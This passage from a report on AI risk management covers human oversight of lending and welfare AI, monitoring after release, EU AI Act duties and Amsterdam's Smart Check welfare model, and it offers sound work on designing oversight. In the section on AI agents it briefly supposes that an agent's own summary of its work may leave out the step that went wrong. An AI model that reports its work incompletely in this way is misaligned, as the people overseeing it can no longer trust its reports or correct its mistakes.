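After the JRC experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 participants about their real work. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they put the company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, but their answers suggest that better judgement alone will not protect applicants if the employer's rules conflict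 with it.

People whose whole job is to find social and ethical risks face similar limits. Rismani and colleagues found that these reviewers often have no power to make product teams act. Reporting a serious problem may also hurt a reviewer's career if promotion depends on good relations with those teams.

The bank's incentives are similar. Because managers see defaults but not wrongful refusals, an officer who wants to avoid blame has reason to agree with every refusal the assistant recommends. The officer may do this without trusting the assistant at all, though an outside observer might mistake it for automation bias.

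The healthcare trial shows how a questionnaire can confuse these factors. The cybersecurity team scored lower on motivation and commitment, which Kioskli and colleagues attribute to fatigue from its workload. If they are right, the questionnaire recorded a staffing problem as a trait of the team. Resilience training may help people cope with an excessive workload but does not reduce it.

### What overseers need

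Oversight depends partly on how an organisation designs people's jobs, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls an overlooked but critical aspect of oversight. The evidence above suggests four conditions.

An officer who handles 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Checking the documents takes ten, so nobody can check every file and also do the rest of the job. The bank could halve the target, or require full checks only when the assistant recommends refusal. If it recommends refusal ten times a day, the checks would take an hour and 40 minutes. The second option would protect people from wrongful refusals, but would do less for those who take on loans they cannot afford.

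Overseers need evidence that did not come from the AI, such as a loan applicant's original payslip, and they need to know where the system tends to fail. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, organisations typically give the role either to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. A bank may need both, because a loan officer may understand mortgages well but not know how the AI assistant handles photographs.

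An officer should have the authority to reverse a recommendation or hold a file back without asking a manager whose bonus depends on speed. Written rules on when to override would help, because unrestricted discretion also lets people apply their own prejudices, as some participants did in the JRC experiment. The bank should review overrides for signs of bias, but not penalise officers simply for making many.

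**Feedback on errors.** Officers should learn the results of appeals against their decisions. Few people appeal, so the bank should also have a second officer re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

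An organisation that cannot meet these conditions should not count human review as a strong control when it estimates the remaining risk. It may do better to redesign the system or use it for fewer tasks.

### When AI agents do the work

Most research on oversight assumes that a system gives one answer and a person then decides what to do with it. AI agents, however, carry out whole tasks, often with few points where anyone reviews their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three established arrangements. A person can be "in the loop" and approve each decision, "on the loop" and step in when something looks wrong, or "over the loop" and set goals and review overall results. The paper observes that all three assume the system is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, and that its output goes to a person.

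Suppose the bank replaces its assistant with an agent that requests documents, contacts employers, checks debts, makes a decision and writes to the applicant. Each application takes 50 steps, and the agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them. If the mistakes are independent and the agent corrects none of them, about 40 per cent of applications will contain at least one:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

An officer who had to approve all 50 steps of 40 applications a day would get 2,000 requests, or one every 14 seconds, and would soon approve them without reading them. But an officer who saw only the final decision would have to find any mistake made in the 49 steps before it.

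The bank therefore has to choose which steps need approval. It makes sense to choose those that could seriously affect someone or are hard to undo. Refusing a loan is an obvious example. Phoning an employer is easier to overlook, but it reveals that the applicant wants to borrow money, which can't be undone. The agent could request a clearer copy of a payslip without approval.

All four conditions become harder to meet. Reviewing a long task takes longer than reviewing a single recommendation, so an officer may have time for only a few cases a day. The officer also needs a record of what the agent did and which documents it used, because the agent's own summary may leave out the step that went wrong. A second AI system could search the record for problems, but the bank would have to test that system too. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that check software for security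 flaws rely too much on another tool's assurances, a problem much like automation bias in people.

Supervisors need the authority to act before harm occurs. Article 14 requires a way to stop a system in a safe state, but stopping an agent halfway through an application may leave the applicant with no decision and a house purchase about to fall through. The bank needs to decide in advance who will finish the interrupted work, and by when. It also needs enough trained officers to finish it, and they will be hard to find if the bank cut their jobs when it bought the agent.

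Feedback takes longer to arrive and is harder to interpret. A complaint in June may concern a document that the agent misread in March, and the officer who approved the final letter may never have seen that document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a "tracing" condition, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An officer who only approves the last step hardly meets that condition. The bank should make a named person responsible for the agent's permissions and review points, and send that person the errors that officers and applicants report.

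## Monitoring after release and repeating the assessment

An assessment made before release is a forecast, and the conditions it assumed soon change. Suppose the bank tests its lending assistant in January and finds an equally low error rate for every group. By December the provider may have installed a newer model that is better on average but worse at reading handwritten documents. Officers who opened every payslip in the first month may have stopped doing so. The applicants may also change. If a local factory closes, many people will apply with redundancy pay and short contracts, which hardly appeared in the test files. Engineers call such changes in the data "drift".

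*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), found few agreed methods for monitoring AI systems after release. It drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, and repeated NIST's earlier warning that laboratory tests cannot reproduce real use.

A system's decisions can also distort the data that people later use to check it. Suppose the benefits office investigates 1,000 claims a year from two groups of equal size, and 5 per cent of claims in each group are false. In the first year it investigates 600 claims from group B and 400 from group A, chosen at random within each group, and finds 30 false claims in group B and 20 in group A. If it divides the next year's investigations in proportion to the fraud it found, it will check 600 and 400 again and find about the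 same number of false claims. Its records will show 50 per cent more fraud in group B every year, although the true rates are equal. The office can discover this by comparing the share of investigated claims that were false in each group, or by checking a random sample of all claims.

### When to assess again

The bank should decide in advance which events will reopen the assessment. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked for "deviation thresholds", limits that prompt a review when a measurement moves too far from its starting level. If managers choose the limit after seeing the figures, they can easily choose one that the figures meet.

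| Trigger | Example at the bank | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The provider installs a new version | Tests on old files with known answers, by group |
| New group of people | The bank starts lending to students | The list of affected people, and tests on students' documents |
| New use | Managers use the summaries to set interest rates | The whole assessment, including whether to use AI at all |
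| New working conditions | The daily target rises from 40 files to 50 | The analysis of officers' checks |
| More complaints | Complaints double in three months | The causes, and the likelihood scores |
| Change in the law | A new duty or ban takes effect | The criteria for acceptable risk |
| Failure elsewhere | Another lender finds wrongful refusals by the same assistant | A search of the bank's own files for the same fault |

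The bank also needs to repeat the assessment on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, because several small changes can add up without any of them reaching a threshold.

A model update might correct 100 wrong recommendations in one group and introduce 100 in another, leaving the total number of errors unchanged. The bank can detect this by running the same files through both versions, but only if it knows about the update. Its contract should therefore require notice of updates and let it keep the old version until it has finished testing.

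### What to monitor, and who acts

A monitoring plan for social harm has to follow people's experience as well as the model's output. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Signal | How the bank collects it | What prompts action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in each group | A second officer re-examines a random sample without seeing the first decision | A gap above the bank's limit | The head of lending, who can suspend recommendations to refuse |
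| Overrides | A log by branch and by group of applicants | A rate near zero, or a large difference between groups | The branch manager, who checks workloads and reads a sample of files |
| Appeals | Numbers, waiting times and results, by group | A rise in successful appeals, or a group that hardly ever appeals | The head of appeals, who reports the causes to the head of lending |
| Complaints | One log for letters, calls and branch visits, whether or not the person mentions AI | Twice the usual number, or one grave case | The complaints manager |
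| Contact with affected people | Talks every three months with refused applicants and a debt advice charity | A harm that is missing from the bank's list | The person responsible for the impact assessment |

Most of these signals have more than one explanation. If overrides fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the assistant may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Appeals can also mislead. In the earlier example, only 72 of the 720 people wrongly refused a loan appealed, partly because the refusal letter gave no reason. A clearer letter might double the appeals even if wrongful refusals did not increase. A manager who mistook that rise for a failure might bring back the bad letter, so the bank should read appeals alongside the re-examined sample.

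The people who complain are also not typical users. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found people do not report problems if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can. Regular talks with a charity cost little and reach some of the people who would never write to complain.

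Participants raised two further problems with measurement. One was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to score well on it. If the bank rewards branch managers for having few complaints, the easiest way to earn the reward is to make complaining harder. The other was the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. The bank can count crashes and response times automatically, but it has to seek out people who have stopped applying.

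To compare groups, the bank can use the amended AI Act's wider legal basis for processing sensitive data, which has covered deployers since 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that deployers' own actions can cause bias, and mentions tools that score applications for public permits. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The deployer must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article permits this processing but does not require the bank to check for bias.

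### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a good plan can miss a real difference if there are too few people in a group. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the false positive rate, here the share of reliable applicants whom it wrongly refuses, is 5 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in another. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

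The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the rates were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The figure 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

1. The terms in square brackets are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, which add up to 0.1211.
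2. Multiplying by 2.802², or about 7.85, gives 0.951.
3. Dividing by 0.03², or 0.0009, gives about 1,060.

The bank therefore needs about 1,060 people in each group, counting only those it should not refuse. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| False positive rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | about 8,160 |
| 5% and 8% | about 1,060 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
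| 5% and 20%, as at the benefits office | about 73 |

The bank has 8,000 reliable applicants a year. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of them, that is 400 people, and reaching 1,060 would take more than two and a half years. Because the majority group is 19 times as large, the bank knows that group's rate more precisely and needs only about 660 people from the minority, but that still takes 20 months. By then, the bank will have refused loans to about 20 of them because of the extra three percentage points.

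A lender a tenth of the size would see 40 reliable applicants from the minority each year and would need more than 16 years to collect enough data. If it ran the test after one year, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the gap. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a lender is therefore almost no evidence that it treats the groups equally.

These figures also assume that the bank knows which applicants are reliable. It cannot observe whether a person would have repaid a loan it never gave them, so a second officer has to judge from the documents. At ten minutes a file, 660 files take 110 hours. This problem is not limited to lending. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes the correct labels for systems in use as often delayed, costly or unavailable.

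Small deployers still have some useful options:

- **Accept more false alarms.** At a significance level of 20 per cent, the bank would need about 380 people from the minority instead of 660, which it could reach within a year. One test in five would raise a false alarm when no gap exists, but that is tolerable if the first response is just to read more files.
- **Combine results.** The provider could add up figures from many lenders. Article 4a prevents a lender from passing on sensitive personal data for this purpose, but it could send anonymous totals, such as 3 wrongful refusals among 40 people, if nobody could identify individuals from them. Combined figures can hide one lender with bad working practices.
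- **Test matched files.** The bank can give the assistant pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the type of payslip. It can produce hundreds in a day, though they test only the assistant and not the officers.
- **Read every refusal.** With 40 people a year this is realistic. An officer who finds one skipped payslip has found a fault to fix, and doesn't need a statistical test.

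Frequent testing causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If the bank tests new data every month at the 5 per cent level and no gap exists, it has about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Managers who have dismissed several false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

### Acting on a warning

Other industries have often had warnings and failed to act on them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on well-known disasters and concluded that people commonly knew about the hazards beforehand. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a departure from the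 rules because nothing terrible has happened yet. At the bank, a dozen skipped payslips may alarm staff in the first month but seem normal to them by the sixth.

Confidence in a design can have the same effect. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine killed or injured several hospital patients, and people discounted the early incidents because they trusted its design. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. It did not tell pilots about important differences in the MAX version, and fatal crashes followed. A bank makes a similar mistake if it relies on the assistant's good record at another bank, where officers may handle half as many files.

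Monitoring can miss a harm if it tracks the wrong outcome. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health model that was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but measured need by the past cost of their care. Black patients incurred lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias, but comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have made the model appear to work well.

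These histories are persuasive about how organisations fail, but researchers picked them because they ended badly, so they do not show how often organisations ignore warnings without consequences, or how many false alarms the failed organisations also received. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, incentives for persistent critics and honest reviews of near misses. These are sensible lessons from other industries, but Kroll and colleagues did not test them in AI companies.

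Kroll and colleagues also object that monitoring can push responsibility for safety onto operators and users, when a better design would remove the hazard.

Someone still has to act when a signal crosses its threshold. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was after an organisation detected an anomaly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines four responsibilities that the EU's code gives to providers of the most capable models, and a bank could borrow them:

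- **Ownership:** the head of lending has to fix the problem.
- **Support and monitoring:** the risk department collects the figures and challenges the explanation.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors check whether earlier alarms led to any action.
- **Oversight:** a committee of the board deals with whatever remains unresolved.

The bank should set a deadline and a default action for each threshold. For example, if the head of lending has not explained a gap between groups within ten working days, the assistant stops recommending refusals. Without a default action, a busy manager can keep a harmful system running by not answering.

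### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as the systems are in use, and to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Providers must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for this plan.

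Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", so unlawful discrimination in lending can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. Providers normally must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

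Breaches of rights will probably be the hardest incidents to recognise. The definition begins with an "incident or malfunctioning", and Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as the draft guidance's examples. A model that has wrongly refused one group too often since release may have had no downtime or drop in accuracy. Its misclassifications may still bring it within the definition, so a provider should not assume that a steady bias is exempt. But the evidence is usually in appeals and complaints made to the deployer, which the provider sees only if the deployer passes them on.

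It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The 2026 amendments moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, but they did not postpone these two articles, which are in a different chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that both articles have applied since then to providers of AI in regulated products. However, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system until the rules defining one apply. It is safer to have monitoring and reporting procedures working now.

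Systems on the market before the postponed rules begin will be subject to the Act's high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The bank could therefore keep an unchanged assistant from 2026 outside these duties indefinitely, but the benefits office could not do the same with its model. The exemption also gives some providers a reason to delay major improvements.

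The amendments may make the reports more useful to people outside the company. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires them. Providers report incidents to the EU's AI Office for certain systems that run on their own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms. The AI Office then passes the information to national authorities.

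### NIST's workshop on incidents

In the United States, NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the workshop's topics included attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The main areas for further work are updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, helping model developers prepare, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do.

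The last of these matters most to the bank, because a wrongful refusal can involve a provider's model, an officer's workload and a confusing letter. The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, propose one line of work on cybersecurity and another on misuse and malfunction, with harm "particularly to national security and public safety". Slow social harm, such as a gap in refusal rates between two groups, was not central to NIST's plans and does not fit very well into either line of work.

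Even with better guidance, incident reports would be a weak tool for detecting such a gap. A harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one case, according to a source that Rao and colleagues discuss. Each refused applicant sees a single refusal, so only someone with the figures for both groups can see the pattern. Participants also said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

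### Measuring effects in real use

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which began in 2024, has tried to bring evaluation closer to ordinary use. It designed a pilot with three levels of testing. Evaluators first test what an application can do, then ask people to try to make it fail (red teaming), and finally observe people using it for ordinary tasks. By comparing the levels, they can see whether a weakness found in the laboratory matters in practice. The pilot used low-stakes tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. Its findings can help improve the method, but they are not evidence about discrimination or lost rights in real institutions.

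The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to work on a larger scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapt, work around or abandon them. A "metrics hub" then turns these accounts into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience, which organisations can compare across settings.

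FRAME is designed mainly to measure variation between users. Schwartz and Waters point out that a manager given an "11% hallucination rate" rarely learns what the 11 per cent refers to, or which users and conditions it covers. They also cite a workplace study in which staff with generative AI took on more tasks and had more fragmented days, effects that a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

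The March 2026 paper is a plan for infrastructure still in development, and it reports no trial results showing that the indicators predict harm. The design can also miss social harms because its participants are users, while someone whose application is refused may never use the assistant. For serious risks, participants will do safer substitute tasks, which protects them but makes the results less realistic. Organisations that sponsor the trials may also prefer questions about productivity to questions about who is made worse off.

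A deployer can run a smaller trial itself, as Amsterdam did when it piloted its welfare-check model on real applications. The bank could introduce the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its branches and have officers re-examine a sample of decisions from both halves without knowing which half each decision came from. After six months, it could compare wrongful refusals with and without the assistant and interview applicants from both sets of branches about what happened to them after the decision.

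## Amsterdam's welfare-check model from design to withdrawal

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam designed, tested and abandoned Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city had recently seen what could go wrong when the national government used an algorithm to profile parents for childcare benefit fraud. Nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

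Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for welfare checks. It disclosed the model to three news organisations and ran their tests on records it could not legally share. MIT Technology Review's article, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides the statistics.

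### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to eventually take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them uncovering a real problem. Trouw's account, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), stresses that the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city 2.4 million euros a year.

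Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. It later used and then dropped a "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable type of model over more opaque ones. Critics suggested putting the effort into something other than deciding whom to investigate, such as hiring staff for personal contact with residents or finding people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Bodaar later said it was perhaps unfortunate to have started with "one of the most complicated systems".

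### How the model worked

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each input raises or lowers a score, so staff can see why an application scored high. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating.

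The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Sennay Ghebreab of the Civic AI Lab, one of the outside groups the city consulted, warned that old decisions carry old biases. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

The other problem was that more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such a sample will tend to flag too many ordinary applicants unless someone adjusts it.

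### Advice for and against

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for the model in the government's Algorithm Register, also lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design began. The Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

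Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account of working with the Council, describes the Council's input as valuable. The Council objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, the amount of personal data involved, and the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and other variables but continued with the model.

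The argument about data rested on proportionality. The Council put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications, which roughly fits the city's figures. If caseworkers flag 7 people in 100 and more than half of the investigations find nothing, investigators uncover a problem with at most three or four. The model would profile all 100 to find them. Caseworkers were already reading every application, so scrutiny was not new, but the Council doubted that this extra use of people's data was worth it, and bias tests could not settle that question.

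Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected on similar grounds. He also warned that treating migrants and non-migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

### The first bias test

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

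| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged on that measure, and 70 per cent more likely on the third, the false positive rate.

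The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it divides by everyone in the group. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group could therefore be wrongly flagged. The third row matters more to someone whose paperwork is in order. On the fourth row, the model looks worse for Dutch applicants, which is an example of the conflict between fairness measures.

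The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Nationality was not an input, but other inputs were presumably related to it. The model was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

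### The correction

The team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data.

On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not checked for differences between people with and without children.

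Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, now lists the model as out of use but still contains that claim.

### What happened in the pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 (published dates vary). This time, a flag could lead to an investigation, but only if an employee agreed that the application deserved one.

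The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and those it prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers started. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The journalists found that the model also disadvantaged applicants with children.

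Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which fits the mismatch in the training data. The threshold would have been easy to raise, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing on performance because they published the data behind it, while the city's page gives no figures. But their evidence has weaknesses, since the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports maintains that the model entirely replaced caseworkers' selection of applications. If so, the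 comparison between the model and caseworkers depends on the caseworkers' earlier record.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias between men and women. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, a rate 22 per cent higher. The sample-size formula for monitoring requires about 3,200 people of each sex to detect that difference reliably, and the pilot had about 800 of each. Even if both rates were twice as high, it would have needed about 1,400 of each. These rates are made up, but they suggest that the pilot was too small to establish or rule out a moderate bias against women.

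### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Team members wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop, arguing that the model had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The elected city council agreed in April 2024.

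Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Its own staff had done most of the work, and it had no exact total.

### Where the cycle worked and where it failed

| Event | Step in the cycle | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| The city decides to build a model for selecting applications | Scope and context | It counted needless investigations as a harm, but considered mainly ways to select people |
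| The Participation Council objects | Consultation and risk identification | The city acted on the advice about variables but not on the main objection |
| The city tests the model and its caseworkers | Risk analysis | This worked well, though it left out parenthood |
| The team reweights the training data | Treatment | It closed one gap in testing, but the result did not hold in use |
| The city approves the pilot | Evaluation against criteria | Officials went ahead on the strength of the test results, and elected councillors heard about it only that month |
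| The model processes real applications | Monitoring | This revealed the extra investigations, but the sample was small for judging bias |
| The alderman ends the project | Treatment, by avoiding the risk | It removed the model's risks and left the caseworkers' bias in place |

The city decided too early that it should profile welfare applicants. By the time it consulted the Participation Council, staff had been working on the model for two years. The Council's advice could easily change the list of inputs but would have had difficulty changing the project itself. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked.

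Amsterdam also left too late the question of how certain it had to be that an algorithm did not discriminate. The alderman's condition was that the city could rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty, which no test can establish. Amsterdam's audit office had advised the city's executive to decide for itself whether algorithms were fair, and to discuss with the city council how certain it could and should be that they were free of bias. The executive accepted this advice in its reply of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised proposals for the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

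Dutch law did not settle these questions for the city. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, use Smart Check as one of two cases. They argue that choosing the variables, the type of model and the measure of fairness involves value judgements, and that general duties to act carefully, give reasons and avoid prejudice are too abstract to settle those choices. They propose building up published, non-binding judgements on individual cases, so that the next city has earlier cases to draw on.

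### Did the process succeed?

On one reading, Amsterdam's risk management worked. The city tested the model on old applications, tried it on a limited number of new ones, found that it did not work and stopped before a wider launch, whereas the childcare scandal went on for six years. But nobody could have told from the Council's letter that the correction would fail in use, and the age bias that the Council had singled out was not the bias that ended the project.

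This reading is right about the scale of the harm, but it overstates how secure the outcome was. The team wanted to continue, and a different alderman might have let them. Some applicants may also have gone through a needless investigation during the pilot. If a higher threshold and a luckier sample had produced good figures, the city would probably have expanded the system without answering the objection about proportionality.

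On the other reading, that objection should have stopped the project before the city built anything. The applicants would bear the harm, their representatives rejected the plan, and the city spent half a million euros to reach the same conclusion. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Council, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot.

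De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have approved and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. But fear of another scandal was reasonable in the Netherlands in 2022, and the objection about proportionality does not depend on emotion. A stronger reply is that refusing the model also harms people, because the city went back to caseworkers, who, as van der Vliet agrees, were already treating groups unequally. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". An advisory body's objection also differs from a vote by elected representatives, who must also consider taxpayers and future applicants.

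The Council's letter should therefore have led to a decision by the elected city council in March 2022, before the first bias test and a year before the pilot. Councillors might still have approved the experiment, but they would have had to say why the likely benefit justified profiling everyone who applied, and how much uncertainty about bias they would accept.

Amsterdam also did not need a model to look for bias among its caseworkers. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from mid-2024, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add randomly chosen checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. Complaints would not have revealed such bias. The city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023 but did not sort them by type, and since 2020 only four had the word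 "discrimination" in their description. The city could also have run random checks in 2019, and the results could have shown whether it had a problem that a model might solve.

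## Testing whether a framework works

Amsterdam stopped its model before a wider launch, but one case is not enough to establish whether a risk management process reduces harm. Researchers would need to compare Amsterdam with cities that built similar models without such a process. Most research on frameworks has focused on easier questions, such as whether the text covers the right harms or whether staff can complete the forms.

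### What each kind of test can show

The tests in this table run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Question | Evidence needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of harms | Does the framework deal with the harms that matter? | Its text, and an outside list of harms or good practices | Whether anyone follows it |
| Usability | Can ordinary staff complete it? | Pilots with real teams | Whether their answers are right |
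| Consistent results | Do different assessors reach the same conclusion? | Several people who assess the same system separately | Whether they all make the same mistake |
| Compliance | Do organisations do what it requires? | Inspections or public documents, and a list of who has to comply | Whether the required steps help |
| Changed decisions | Do organisations act differently because of it? | A record of what they planned before they used it | Whether the new decisions are better |
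| Less harm | Does it reduce harm to people? | Counts of harm with and without the framework | Whether it would work as well elsewhere |

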